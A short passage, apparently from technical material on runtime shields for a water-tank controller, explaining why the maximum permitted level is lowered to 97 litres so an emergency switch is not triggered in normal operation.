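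The switch can violate the hold time, so it should act only in an emergency. The shield from the tank example lets the level reach 99 litres, which would trip the switch in normal operation. Lowering the maximum permitted level to 97 litres prevents this, and the valve may then open only at 97 − 6 = 91 litres or less.
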